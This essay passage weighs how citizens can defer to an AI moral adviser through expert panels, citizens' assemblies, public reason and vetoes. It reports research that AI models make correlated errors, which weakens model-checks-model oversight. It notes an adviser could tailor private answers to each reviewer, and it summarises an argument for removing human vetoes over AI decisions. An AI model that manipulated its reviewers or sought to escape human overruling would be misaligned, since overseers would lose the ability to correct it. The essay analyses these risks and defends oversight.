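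Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a more modest theorem that allows for this. Suppose 90% of questions are easy, and each person answers these correctly 80% of the time. The other 10% are hard because the evidence misleads people, and each person gets these right only 20% of the time. One person is right 74% of the time overall, and a majority of eleven is right 89% of the time. Adding more people makes the majority more likely to be wrong on the hard questions, so its overall accuracy can never exceed 90%, the share of easy questions.

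Nobody knows what share of moral questions is easy in this sense. When a whole society shares a prejudice, consulting more of its members doesn't help.

### Agreement between witnesses whom nobody would believe alone

Ines might hope that the panellists' agreement could make up for their lack of a track record. Suppose two witnesses, neither of whom anyone would trust, separately tell the same story about a crime. Coherentists, who hold that beliefs can justify one another by fitting together, have used cases like this to argue that agreement can support a story even when neither witness's report supports it alone.

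Michael Huemer once thought that probability theory ruled out any support from agreement between witnesses who have no individual credibility. Each such witness's word multiplies the odds that the story is true by 1. If the two witnesses are also independent, given whether the story is true or false, their combined word multiplies the odds by 1 × 1, which leaves them unchanged. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* he withdraws the objection because the coherentist doesn't need full independence. The second witness only has to be more likely to back up the first when the story is true than when it is false.

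In a contrived example, two reviewers each endorse half of all sound arguments and half of all unsound ones, so neither reviewer's verdict is informative alone. They judge unsound arguments independently, so they jointly endorse a quarter of them. But they always agree about sound arguments, so they jointly endorse half of those. Learning that both reviewers endorsed an argument therefore doubles the odds that it is sound.

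The two reviewers also both reject half of the sound arguments and a quarter of the unsound ones, so two rejections also double the odds that an argument is sound. Huemer noticed the general problem and proposed that a witness lacks credibility alone if her word doesn't change the odds when the other witness fails to support it. This removes the absurd result, but it also means that her word raises the odds before anyone hears from the other witness. Agreement can greatly strengthen weak evidence, but it is hard to find a realistic case in which two witnesses' agreement is evidence when neither's word is evidence alone.

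The crime example is persuasive partly because liars could tell so many different stories. The panel has only two verdicts to choose from, so its members could easily agree by chance. Agreement about details is much stronger evidence. If two reviewers working separately both say that a 200-step argument fails at step 140, they are unlikely to have picked the same step by chance.

### One adviser behind the whole panel

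Marta and her colleagues could easily make the same mistake, for several reasons:

- They all read the version of the argument that the adviser chose to present.
- The adviser may have taught and examined them.
- They grew up in the same period and share many of its moral assumptions.
- They may use the same AI system to check their work.
- They may share an employer, or fear the same public reaction.

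When one person persuades another, Barnett suggests asking how likely the persuasion was to succeed if the argument was good, and how likely if it was bad. If the adviser could have persuaded the five panellists of almost anything, their endorsements add little evidence beyond its own word.

A panel with independent errors offers some protection against an adviser that writes many drafts and picks the most convincing. Only one unsound draft in 3,125 would fool all five reviewers, so the adviser would need about 2,200 unsound drafts for an even chance of producing one. If one unsound draft in ten fooled all five, the adviser would need only seven.

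The adviser also answers the panellists' questions. If it answers privately, it can tell the economist that the policy will save the pension system and the priest that it honours the value of life. Each might then endorse the argument for a reason the other would reject. Publishing every question and answer would let the rest of the 200 notice this.

### Five ways to reduce common error

The first remedy is to choose reviewers from rival moral traditions. Barnett's calculations show why this could work so well. Suppose two students each answer five questions in six correctly. If one copies the other, their shared answer is right 83% of the time. If they work independently, a shared answer is right 96% of the time. If their strengths are so complementary that they are never both wrong, a shared answer is always right. A utilitarian and a Kantian might complement each other in this way, though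 surely not perfectly.

Some reviewers would reject any argument that adds up people's wellbeing. Ines learns very little if such a reviewer rejects this one, but she would learn much more if the reviewer endorsed it. Reviewers from rival traditions can also share a prejudice, as an Anglican bishop and a sceptical philosopher in eighteenth-century England might have about married women's property.

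The country could also keep the reviewers apart. This stops them from copying one another, but it also stops them from pointing out gaps in the argument that others have missed, and it doesn't protect them from a misleading text that they all read. The country can get most of the benefits of both separation and discussion by having each reviewer write down her verdict and reasons alone, then letting them meet, and publishing what they thought before and after.

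Paying critics to find faults gives them a reason to look for what others missed. But a critic whose job is to object will object to sound arguments too, so Ines learns nothing from the mere fact that someone objected. The country should pay for faults that other reviewers confirm. If 200 people were able to claim a large reward and none did for two years, that would be evidence that the argument had no fault of the kind the reward covered. But if someone claimed the reward for showing that a moral premise was false, reviewers would have trouble agreeing on whether they had earned it.

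Evidence suggests that a second AI adviser may not be a very independent check, even if a different company built it. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one multiple-choice test, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random errors would have matched a third of the time, because each question had three wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the most accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

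Shashwat Goel and colleagues found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own. A second adviser might therefore approve of the first adviser's argument partly because the second would have made the same mistake.

These tests had answer keys, which ethics lacks, but models also converge on questions with no right answer. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers fell into two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. If models from rival companies recommended the same population policy, Ines couldn't tell from their agreement whether the policy was right, because they might have agreed even if it was wrong.

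All three studies used models that are now well out of date. If models' errors have kept growing more alike as models have improved, the advisers of 2026 would be even less independent. People and AI systems may complement each other better, as they did in the 2026 physics test. The second adviser would therefore probably be more useful attacking the argument than voting on it, because people can check its objections, whereas its approval may only repeat the first adviser's error.

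The last remedy is to measure common error directly by planting flawed arguments among the real ones. Airports do something similar with software that adds images of weapons to X-ray pictures of luggage and records whether screeners notice. In a similar test reported in 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues sent reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, a paper with eight deliberate weaknesses. The 221 who returned reports mentioned two on average, and 16% mentioned none.

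The planted arguments must be as persuasive as the adviser's own, and the reviewers must not be able to tell the two apart. The country should plant sound arguments as well, since otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. It should record how often each reviewer accepts a flawed argument and, above all, how often all five accept the same one.

Suppose the panel reviews 30 flawed arguments and at least one member catches each flaw. The country can then be fairly confident that fewer than 10% of similar flawed arguments would fool all five members. Because all five endorse a sound argument 59% of the time, their unanimous endorsement would have a likelihood ratio of at least about 6. If they passed 300 such tests, the ratio would be at least about 59. Nobody could review 300 arguments that each took two years to learn, so most of the tests would have to be short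 arguments or altered passages from longer ones.

Planted arguments can show how often reviewers miss a gap in the logic or a word that changes its meaning, because the test writers know where the flaw is. But the writers would share any false moral premise that everybody believes, so they can't test how often reviewers accept one. The measured rate of common error is therefore likely to be too low for the mistakes that a society would find hardest to notice.

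### What disagreement should tell a citizen

Suppose Oskar replaces one of the panellists and rejects the argument while the other four endorse it. If the reviewers' errors are independent, his dissent cuts the ratio from 1,845 to 51. But if one unsound argument in ten fools everyone, a four-to-one vote has a higher ratio than a unanimous one, about 540 compared with 5.9, because Oskar's rejection proves that this argument doesn't fool everyone.

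That result assumes that such arguments never fail to fool a reviewer. If they fooled each reviewer 95% of the time, the split vote would have a ratio of 16 and the unanimous one 7.6. If they were no more persuasive than sound arguments, the split vote would be very slightly worse than the unanimous one. So unanimity should worry Ines most when she suspects that something other than soundness could lead all the reviewers to the same verdict.

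The Babylonian Talmud records a ruling that if every judge in a capital case votes to convict, the defendant goes free. The reason given is that the court must wait overnight in case the judges think of something in the defendant's favour, and judges who are already unanimous will not think of anything.

Ines can learn more from Oskar's reasons than from the count. If he says that step 140 doesn't follow, the other four can check it. If they concede, the argument fails as it stands, even though four people endorsed it. If they answer him and he withdraws the objection, she has better evidence for the argument than if nobody had objected. But he may accept every step and reject the premise that extra lives make the world better. Then she learns that people who understand the argument equally well can still disagree about its starting point, and she has good reason to consider that premise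 for herself.

Some philosophers think that discovering disagreement requires people to suspend judgement. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* (2022) sets out the reply that numbers matter, because a majority can be more likely to be right than its members are alone. Ines could use that reply if the four had reached their verdicts in different ways. If all four learned the premise from the adviser, their majority over Oskar is much weaker evidence.

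She should also ask when the government chose the panel. If 100 of the 200 accept the argument, a minister who already knows their opinions can appoint five who will all endorse it, whether or not it is sound. The country could prevent this by drawing the panel by lot before anyone announces a verdict, and by publishing what the other 195 think.

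## Whether a society may act on reasons most members cannot follow

Suppose the five panellists never made mistakes and every citizen knew it. They endorse the argument, a majority votes for the policy, and a teacher whose school loses money asks the government why. The government could truthfully answer that the policy is right, and she would have excellent evidence for that. But she still couldn't tell what made the policy right, whether anyone had considered her pupils, or what would have to change before the country should reverse it.

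A perfectly reliable panel would settle whether the advice is sound but leave open whether the people who will live under the policy are owed reasons they can assess. Someone who defers to a friend about a moral question mostly binds herself, but the teacher has to live with the policy whether or not she trusts the panel.

Governments already act on many reasons that few citizens can follow. For example, hardly anyone can check the calculations used to set how much capital a bank must hold. But nearly everyone wants banks to stay solvent, and the experts only work out how to achieve that. The adviser's argument, however, is about what the country should aim for, so the teacher can't assume that she and the experts want the same thing.

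### Citizens' panels as stand-ins for the public

One proposal is to let ordinary citizens study the question on everyone else's behalf. In 2012 the political scientists Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren argued that people could treat a citizens' panel as a trusted source on matters they have no time to study. Warren and Gastil developed the idea in *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?* (2015). In their view, trusting someone about a subject means judging that she is competent in it and has your interests in view. Politicians and lobbyists often know a lot, but they tend to reason towards conclusions they already favour. Citizens with no stake in an issue are less partisan but usually know little about it. A panel chosen by lottery that then studies the issue could be both well informed and fairly impartial.

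Warren and Gastil add that deciding to trust is itself a judgement, which a citizen can make well or badly. On this view, Ines still governs herself when she follows a panel, provided she has good grounds for trusting it.

In 2004, a citizens' assembly of 170 people in British Columbia spent ten months studying the province's voting system. More than 90% of them supported a rather complex replacement. In a referendum the next year, 57.7% of voters backed it, just short of the 60% it needed. Most voters knew little about the new system. Surveys by Fred Cutler and colleagues suggest that about three-fifths of them mainly wanted to know whether the assembly's members were people like themselves, while a more educated group also asked whether the assembly was competent. The more voters knew about the assembly, the more they trusted it and the more likely they were to vote yes.

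By the time the province voted again in 2009, the public had largely forgotten the assembly, and support for the reform fell to 39%. Warren and Gastil take this as evidence that the assembly had served as a trusted source. The evidence is suggestive, but much else can change in four years, and people who like a reform may also read more about the assembly that proposed it.

### Lafont's objection

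The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks that following a panel in this way is undemocratic. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017), she points out that supporters expect a panel to be both a mirror, because a lottery gives it the same spread of opinions as the public, and a filter, because study and discussion improve those opinions. But a panel that works well as a filter stops being a mirror, because its members change their minds while people who missed the discussion do not. Lafont calls it "usurpation" to present the panel's later view as the voice of the people.

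Supporters could say instead that the panel deserves a hearing because its judgement is better than the public's. Lafont answers that this is an argument for rule by the better informed, and that on many subjects experts would be better informed than the panel.

Lafont also denies that Ines can assume the panel reached the conclusion Ines would have reached, because the members who voted against the majority heard the same evidence. Lafont calls deference blind when a citizen has no reason to expect a decision to match the one she would have made with the same information.

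That charge is too strong when a citizen has no settled view. If 70 of 100 randomly chosen people come to support a policy, and Ines knows of no relevant difference between herself and them, there is about a 70% chance that she would have come to support it too. But she may know of such a difference. Suppose a panel of 100 citizens studies the population policy and reports the following.

| View of the 10 billion lives at the start | Panellists | Support the policy at the end |
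|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, or unsure | 40 | 38 |
| Unacceptable | 60 | 24 |
| Everyone | 100 | 62 |

The panel supports the policy by 62 to 38. Ines initially finds the 10 billion lives unacceptable, so the second row is the relevant one for her, and it suggests only a 40% chance that she would have changed her mind. If the panel published only its final vote, it would mislead her about that chance.

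No such table can resolve Lafont's deeper objection. Citizens use the law to coerce one another, so she thinks they owe one another reasons that everyone can reasonably accept. A forecast that the teacher would have been persuaded is not a reason for the policy, and it doesn't persuade her. "Democracies are stuck with the people they have," Lafont writes, and she counts reforms as democratic only if those people come to accept them.

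Lafont's critics reply that nobody can examine every law, and that people who vote for a party also accept many decisions they have never looked into. Lafont doesn't object to deferring to a party, because voters can choose one that shares their values. A more promising reply is that citizens can judge when to defer. They might follow a nearly unanimous panel on an unfamiliar subject, but study the reasons when the panel is split or contradicts something they firmly believe. MacKenzie and Warren likewise regard a split panel as a signal to take part rather than to trust. This approach would work for much of ordinary politics, but it would help the country less, because Ines would have to examine the reasons in exactly the sort of case where she can't follow them.

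Lafont would keep citizens' panels but use them to prompt public debate rather than settle it. If a representative panel rejected the policy after hearing from Marta and Oskar, for example, opponents could use its verdict to challenge a majority that had never thought about the 10 billion lives.

As a compromise, Ballange (2024) proposes trusting panels only if their deliberations were public throughout and their members can reasonably justify the outcome to citizens who did not take part. The country could easily meet the first condition. It could meet the second for the premises of the adviser's argument, but could hardly do so for the two years of reasoning that support them.

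### What a panel's findings do to voters

The best evidence on whether panels inform people or only steer them comes from Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review. Since 2010, panels of 20 to 24 voters have spent several days questioning advocates on both sides of a ballot measure and, usually, neutral experts. Each panel writes one page with its main findings and the best arguments for and against the measure, and the state prints that page in the pamphlet it sends to voters.

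Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge*, pooled experiments on 13 such panels in five American states. The researchers randomly varied what 10,872 registered voters read before an election, then asked them whether factual claims about the measures were true. Voters picked the correct answer 44% of the time without the panel's page, and reading it raised this by about 10 percentage points. The paper also says that voters who read the page were right about 60% of the time, which would be a larger gain. In a smaller comparison, people who read only the panel's page were right 50% of the time, compared with 44% for those who read only the official guide.

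Democrats and Republicans learned about equally from the page. Of the 69 claims that enough people answered, 21 showed a clear improvement after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and the other 48 showed no clear change.

Oregon's first panel reviewed a measure on mandatory minimum prison sentences in 2010 and opposed it by 21 to 3. Conservative members turned against the measure even though the Republican Party favoured it. The panel's page was the only one that produced no overall gain in knowledge, yet it seems to have changed many votes. In an online experiment that Warren and Gastil describe, about two-thirds of voters who had not read the page supported the measure, compared with 40% of those who had.

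Readers who change their votes without learning more facts may be following the panel, or they may have learned something that true-or-false questions miss. *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review*, an earlier analysis, reports that the page affected readers' knowledge and how they traded off competing values. Readers also became less sure how to vote and more likely to want further information, which would be surprising if they were copying the panel's verdict. Gastil (2015), in *Beyond Endorsements and Partisan Cues*, argues that such readers can use what they learn to make independent choices.

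These experiments can't show whether readers were persuaded by the panel's reasons or deferred to its vote, because they saw both on the same page. A better test would show some people only the vote, others only the reasons, and others both. Landes and colleagues ran a similar test with AI advice in 2026 and found that a bare recommendation moved people almost as far as one with good reasons. If a citizens' panel had the same effect, many of the people who agreed with it would be deferring, even if they had seen its reasons.

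Panels also reach only part of the public. In a 2014 survey, 54% of Oregon voters had heard of the review, and two-thirds of those, or about 36% of voters, had read its findings. 48% of Oregonians rated the panels' judgement as good or very good, the same as for juries, compared with 19% for Congress. But *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?* (Mar and Gastil, 2021) found that people in three American states were on average unsure about such panels or inclined to distrust them. Describing how the panels worked did not raise that trust, and one result suggests that hearing about balanced partisan testimony lowered it. A government therefore can't count on people trusting a procedure because it is fair.

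Oregon's panellists could understand what they reported, and much of it was facts that somebody could check. Observers praised the 2010 panels in almost every respect, but found that they had not examined the values behind the measures well enough. The adviser's argument is mostly about values, so these results apply only partly to the country.

A hundred citizens who can't follow the argument could still question Marta and Oskar, find out which premises the two disagree about, and say whether those premises are acceptable to people who will live with the results. If the government asked them to certify that step 140 follows from step 139, it would only add another link to the report chain.

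### What public reason requires

Lafont's demand for reasons that everyone can accept belongs to a tradition philosophers call public reason. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that when constitutional basics or questions of basic justice are at stake, citizens should justify political power to one another in terms that all reasonable citizens could accept, whatever their religion or philosophy. He let them appeal to uncontroversial scientific conclusions, even though most people can't check them. This exception doesn't cover the adviser's argument, because even people who understand it disagree about whether it succeeds.

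Other philosophers have proposed stricter and looser versions of the requirement, and the adviser's argument passes some of them.

| What the law must rest on | Does the adviser's argument pass? |
|---|---|
| Reasons that all reasonable citizens share | No, because many of them reject the premise about extra lives |
| Reasons that citizens can assess by common standards, even if they disagree | The premises may pass, but most of their two-year defence does not |
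| A good enough reason for each citizen in her own terms, which may differ from her neighbour's | Only for citizens whose own values support the policy |
| Reasons that citizens would accept if they reasoned perfectly | Probably, if the argument is sound |

The third version, which Gerald Gaus defended, could make the policy legitimate even if nobody understood the adviser. One citizen might support it because it would save more lives, and another because it would protect her pension. But then their own reasons would justify the policy to them, rather than the adviser's argument. Gaus also asked only what people would conclude after a respectable amount of reasoning, and two years of full-time study is surely more than that.

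The last version is much easier to satisfy because it concerns a hypothetical citizen. The teacher can find out what a perfectly rational version of herself would say only by asking the panel.

Some philosophers reject public reason altogether. David Enoch, who also defends moral deference, doubts that reasonable disagreement gives the government a special reason to hold back from a policy that is in fact right. Keeping the present policy isn't neutral, because the country's existing family payments and school budgets also rest on a view about how many children there should be, one that many reasonable people reject. If contested moral premises made a policy illegitimate, the country might have no legitimate policy. It seems more sensible to ask for a fair way of choosing between contested policies, and to keep the strict requirement for basic rights.

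### Knowing better and having the right to rule

Even if Marta knows what the country should do, that doesn't give her the right to decide it. As David Estlund puts it in *Democratic Authority* (2008), "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He grants that some people know more than others about what is right. But he argues that authority over everybody needs a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view, and he expects reasonable people to dispute any particular list of the wise. This is consistent with how hard it is to agree on a public licence for moral experts.

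Estlund adds that the educated may share some bias that does more harm than their education does good, and that citizens may object on this ground without proving it. The 200 people who can follow the argument all had two years to spare and a talent for abstract reasoning, so one could reasonably suspect that they are unusually comfortable with summing gains and losses across people.

None of this means Ines should ignore Marta. Estlund thinks democracy has authority partly because it tends to make better decisions than chance would, and good advice can help it do so. His objection would apply if the panel's endorsement automatically became law. If citizens adopt the policy by a vote and can repeal it at the next election, they keep the authority to decide.

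That vote might not mean much if citizens had no idea how to judge what they were voting on. John Danaher raised a similar worry in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), where "algocracy" means government that relies on algorithms. In an argument modelled on Estlund's, he argued that algorithms may produce better decisions while leaving people less able to understand those decisions or take part in making them, and that legitimacy depends on people being able to do both. He considered resisting such systems and accommodating them, for example through human review, and concluded that neither was likely to work without sacrificing other things people value in public decision-making.

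The 200 provide a form of human review. The adviser remains almost as opaque to everyone else as before, but they can act on the reviewers' objections. If Oskar publishes one, newspapers can report it and parliament can demand an answer. This protection could shrink over time. If the adviser's next argument took ten years to learn, perhaps only four or five people could ever object.

### A morality known only to a few

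So far the panel has been open about its reasons, but it might get better results by hiding them. Suppose polls show that citizens will reject the policy if they hear about the extra lives, but accept it if the panel says it will save their pensions. The panel thinks the pension argument is weak but is sure the policy is right.

Henry Sidgwick discussed this kind of case in *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874. As a utilitarian, he thought the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. Sometimes an act will produce more happiness if the public doesn't hear it recommended, so Sidgwick concluded that an enlightened few might rightly do in private what it would be wrong to advocate openly. He applied the same reasoning to this conclusion, and wrote that "the doctrine that esoteric morality is expedient should itself be kept esoteric."

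Bernard Williams used the name "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors, for an arrangement in which some people know the real justification for the rules and others only live under them. The second group can't challenge a justification they have never heard. Williams doubted that such an arrangement could exist in an open society without manipulation.

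Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010). They argue that if consequences make an act right, and publicity changes the consequences, then some acts will be right only if they stay secret. In one of their milder examples, people may give more to charity in total if the public standard is modest enough to seem achievable, even if most of them ought to give more than it requires. They also explain why most people find secrecy repugnant. A general habit of condemning it does a lot of good, so a utilitarian should usually encourage the habit.

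The adviser's argument is difficult but not secret. Anyone may read it and, with enough time and ability, try to refute it. But an intermediary who agreed with Sidgwick would be much less useful to Ines. Suppose the reviewer who endorses 90% of sound arguments and 20% of unsound ones also vouches for half of the arguments she thinks fail, because she privately favours the policy. She now endorses 95% of sound arguments and 60% of unsound ones. Her endorsement multiplies the odds that an argument is sound by 1.6 instead of 4.5, so someone who started from even odds would be 61% confident instead of 82%.

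Ines would lose this evidence even if the reviewer never lied, because she couldn't rule out a lie. A utilitarian can therefore accept a case against secrecy, since an arrangement that depends on vouching can't last if the people who vouch have a reputation for deceiving others when it's useful. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could answer that this only shows how rare and well hidden the deception would have to be, but that answer is unlikely to reassure the teacher.

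### Handing decisions to AI

Estlund, Danaher and Lafont all care about more than whether a decision is right. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) gives far more weight to the quality of decisions. It argues that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes choices, provided they reflect on moral questions and change their values when they find good reasons to. Bentham's Bulldog thinks such systems could be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and fast enough to cope with very rapid technological change.

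He mentions the country's dilemma, saying that if people remained in control and learned that they ought to create the world of the Repugnant Conclusion, they probably wouldn't do it. More generally, he expects people to reject the moral corrections they most need, because they have already made the ones they found easy.

He does not want to hand over power until AI systems have shown that they are not scheming, have stable preferences, are good at philosophy, and can make smaller decisions well. He also wants a period in which people make high-stakes decisions in consultation with AI. The country's arrangement would fit that period quite well. He and the panel's defenders disagree about what comes afterwards, when he would no longer let people overrule the AI. He compares a human veto to letting a complete amateur veto the chess moves of Magnus Carlsen, one of the strongest players in history.

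An amateur who can't follow Magnus Carlsen's chess moves can still check his results, but moral advisers have no comparable record. Bentham's Bulldog suggests using benchmarks and surveys of professional philosophers to identify AI systems that are good enough at philosophy. These would provide some evidence, but neither could replace a record like Carlsen's.

He answers the worry that people would lose their say by arguing that few people object to denying children the vote, and that nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer must have a say in which treatments researchers develop. He also finds it plausible that democratic participation is valuable only as a means to good decisions. But the two comparisons are imperfect, because everybody agrees about what a cancer treatment is for, and children get the vote when they grow up.

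His strongest reply is that even if participation matters in itself, the stakes could outweigh it. In the future, most conscious beings may be digital, and people might mistreat them on an enormous scale. If AI systems were more likely to take digital beings' interests seriously, handing them power could benefit billions of beings for every person who lost a vote.

Part of this benefit would go to minds that would exist anyway, and most moral views would count that part. But much of the value he has in mind comes from filling distant regions of space with new, happy minds. Doing so is that valuable only if creating extra happy lives makes the world much better, which is close to the premise that Marta and Oskar dispute. People who reject the premise would be giving up their votes for something they don't think is valuable.

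Bentham's Bulldog proposes a compromise in which humans keep control of the solar system and AI systems decide what happens to the rest of the universe. Citizens would then still decide their country's population policy. He also suggests that governments guard against power grabs by requiring the leading companies' AI systems to agree before anything goes ahead. This would make it harder for one company to impose its interests, but the models' agreement would be weaker evidence that a decision was right because they share errors.

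### Reversible decisions, delay and a veto

If AI systems take power early, Bentham's Bulldog would like a legal process for people to take it back. The country could apply the same idea to a single policy by raising family payments for five years and letting the increase lapse unless voters renewed it.

This would limit the damage from a mistake only once people had noticed it, and they couldn't detect a mistaken aim from five years of results. The policy is also only partly reversible. The government can stop the payments, but the children will need schools for years. They will also grow up and vote, and they may favor a policy they owe their existence to.

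The country could instead wait before acting, to give critics time to find a flaw in the argument. How much this would help depends on the kind of flaw. Suppose Ines is 82% confident after a single endorsement. If critics had a 30% chance each year of exposing an unsound argument, and never wrongly refuted a sound one, five years without a refutation would raise her confidence to 96%. But if the argument rested on a prejudice that nearly everyone shared, the yearly chance might be only 1%, and five years without a refutation would raise her confidence to just 83%. Waiting would also leave the country without the policy for five years, which would be a loss if the policy was right.

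A veto is harder to assess, because voters would block good policies as well as bad ones. Suppose the panel vouches for 100 policies and is right about 90 of them. Voters, who are worse judges, would veto 40% of the good policies and 60% of the bad ones. If each good policy is a gain of 1 and each bad one a loss of L, the country's total is 90 − 10L without a veto and 54 − 4L with one. In this example, even a veto by fairly ignorant voters is worth having if L is greater than 6, meaning that a bad policy would do more than six times as much harm as a good one would do good.

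| How often the panel is right | Good policies vetoed | Bad policies vetoed | The veto helps if L is greater than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 60% | 6 |
| 70% | 40% | 60% | 1.6 |
| 90% | 60% | 40% | 13.5 |

The last row describes voters with a shared prejudice, who block more good policies than bad ones. For example, an eighteenth-century electorate of husbands would have vetoed a law giving wives control of their property. Bentham's Bulldog worries about cases like this, in which a veto would be worth having only as protection against disaster.

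The figures also show how a veto and reversibility can substitute for each other. If a policy is easy to undo, L is small, and the country can follow a reliable panel without a veto. If the policy is permanent, as handing power to AI systems for good would be, L may be very large, and voters should keep the veto even if the panel is usually right.

A veto also forces the panel to explain itself to the voters, which the calculation leaves out. Voters can apply the veto to the parts they are able to judge. The country could vote once on whether it accepts the premises, including where they lead, and rely on the 200 to judge whether the policy follows from them. The government could then tell the teacher which premises the country had accepted, who said that the policy followed, and how she could campaign to change it.

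This answer would be good enough for a change in family payments, but not for everything an adviser might recommend. Suppose the adviser next argued that the country should limit how many children some families may have. A vote would not protect those families if most other people supported the limit, so they would have good reason to insist on a right that neither the panel nor the majority could override.
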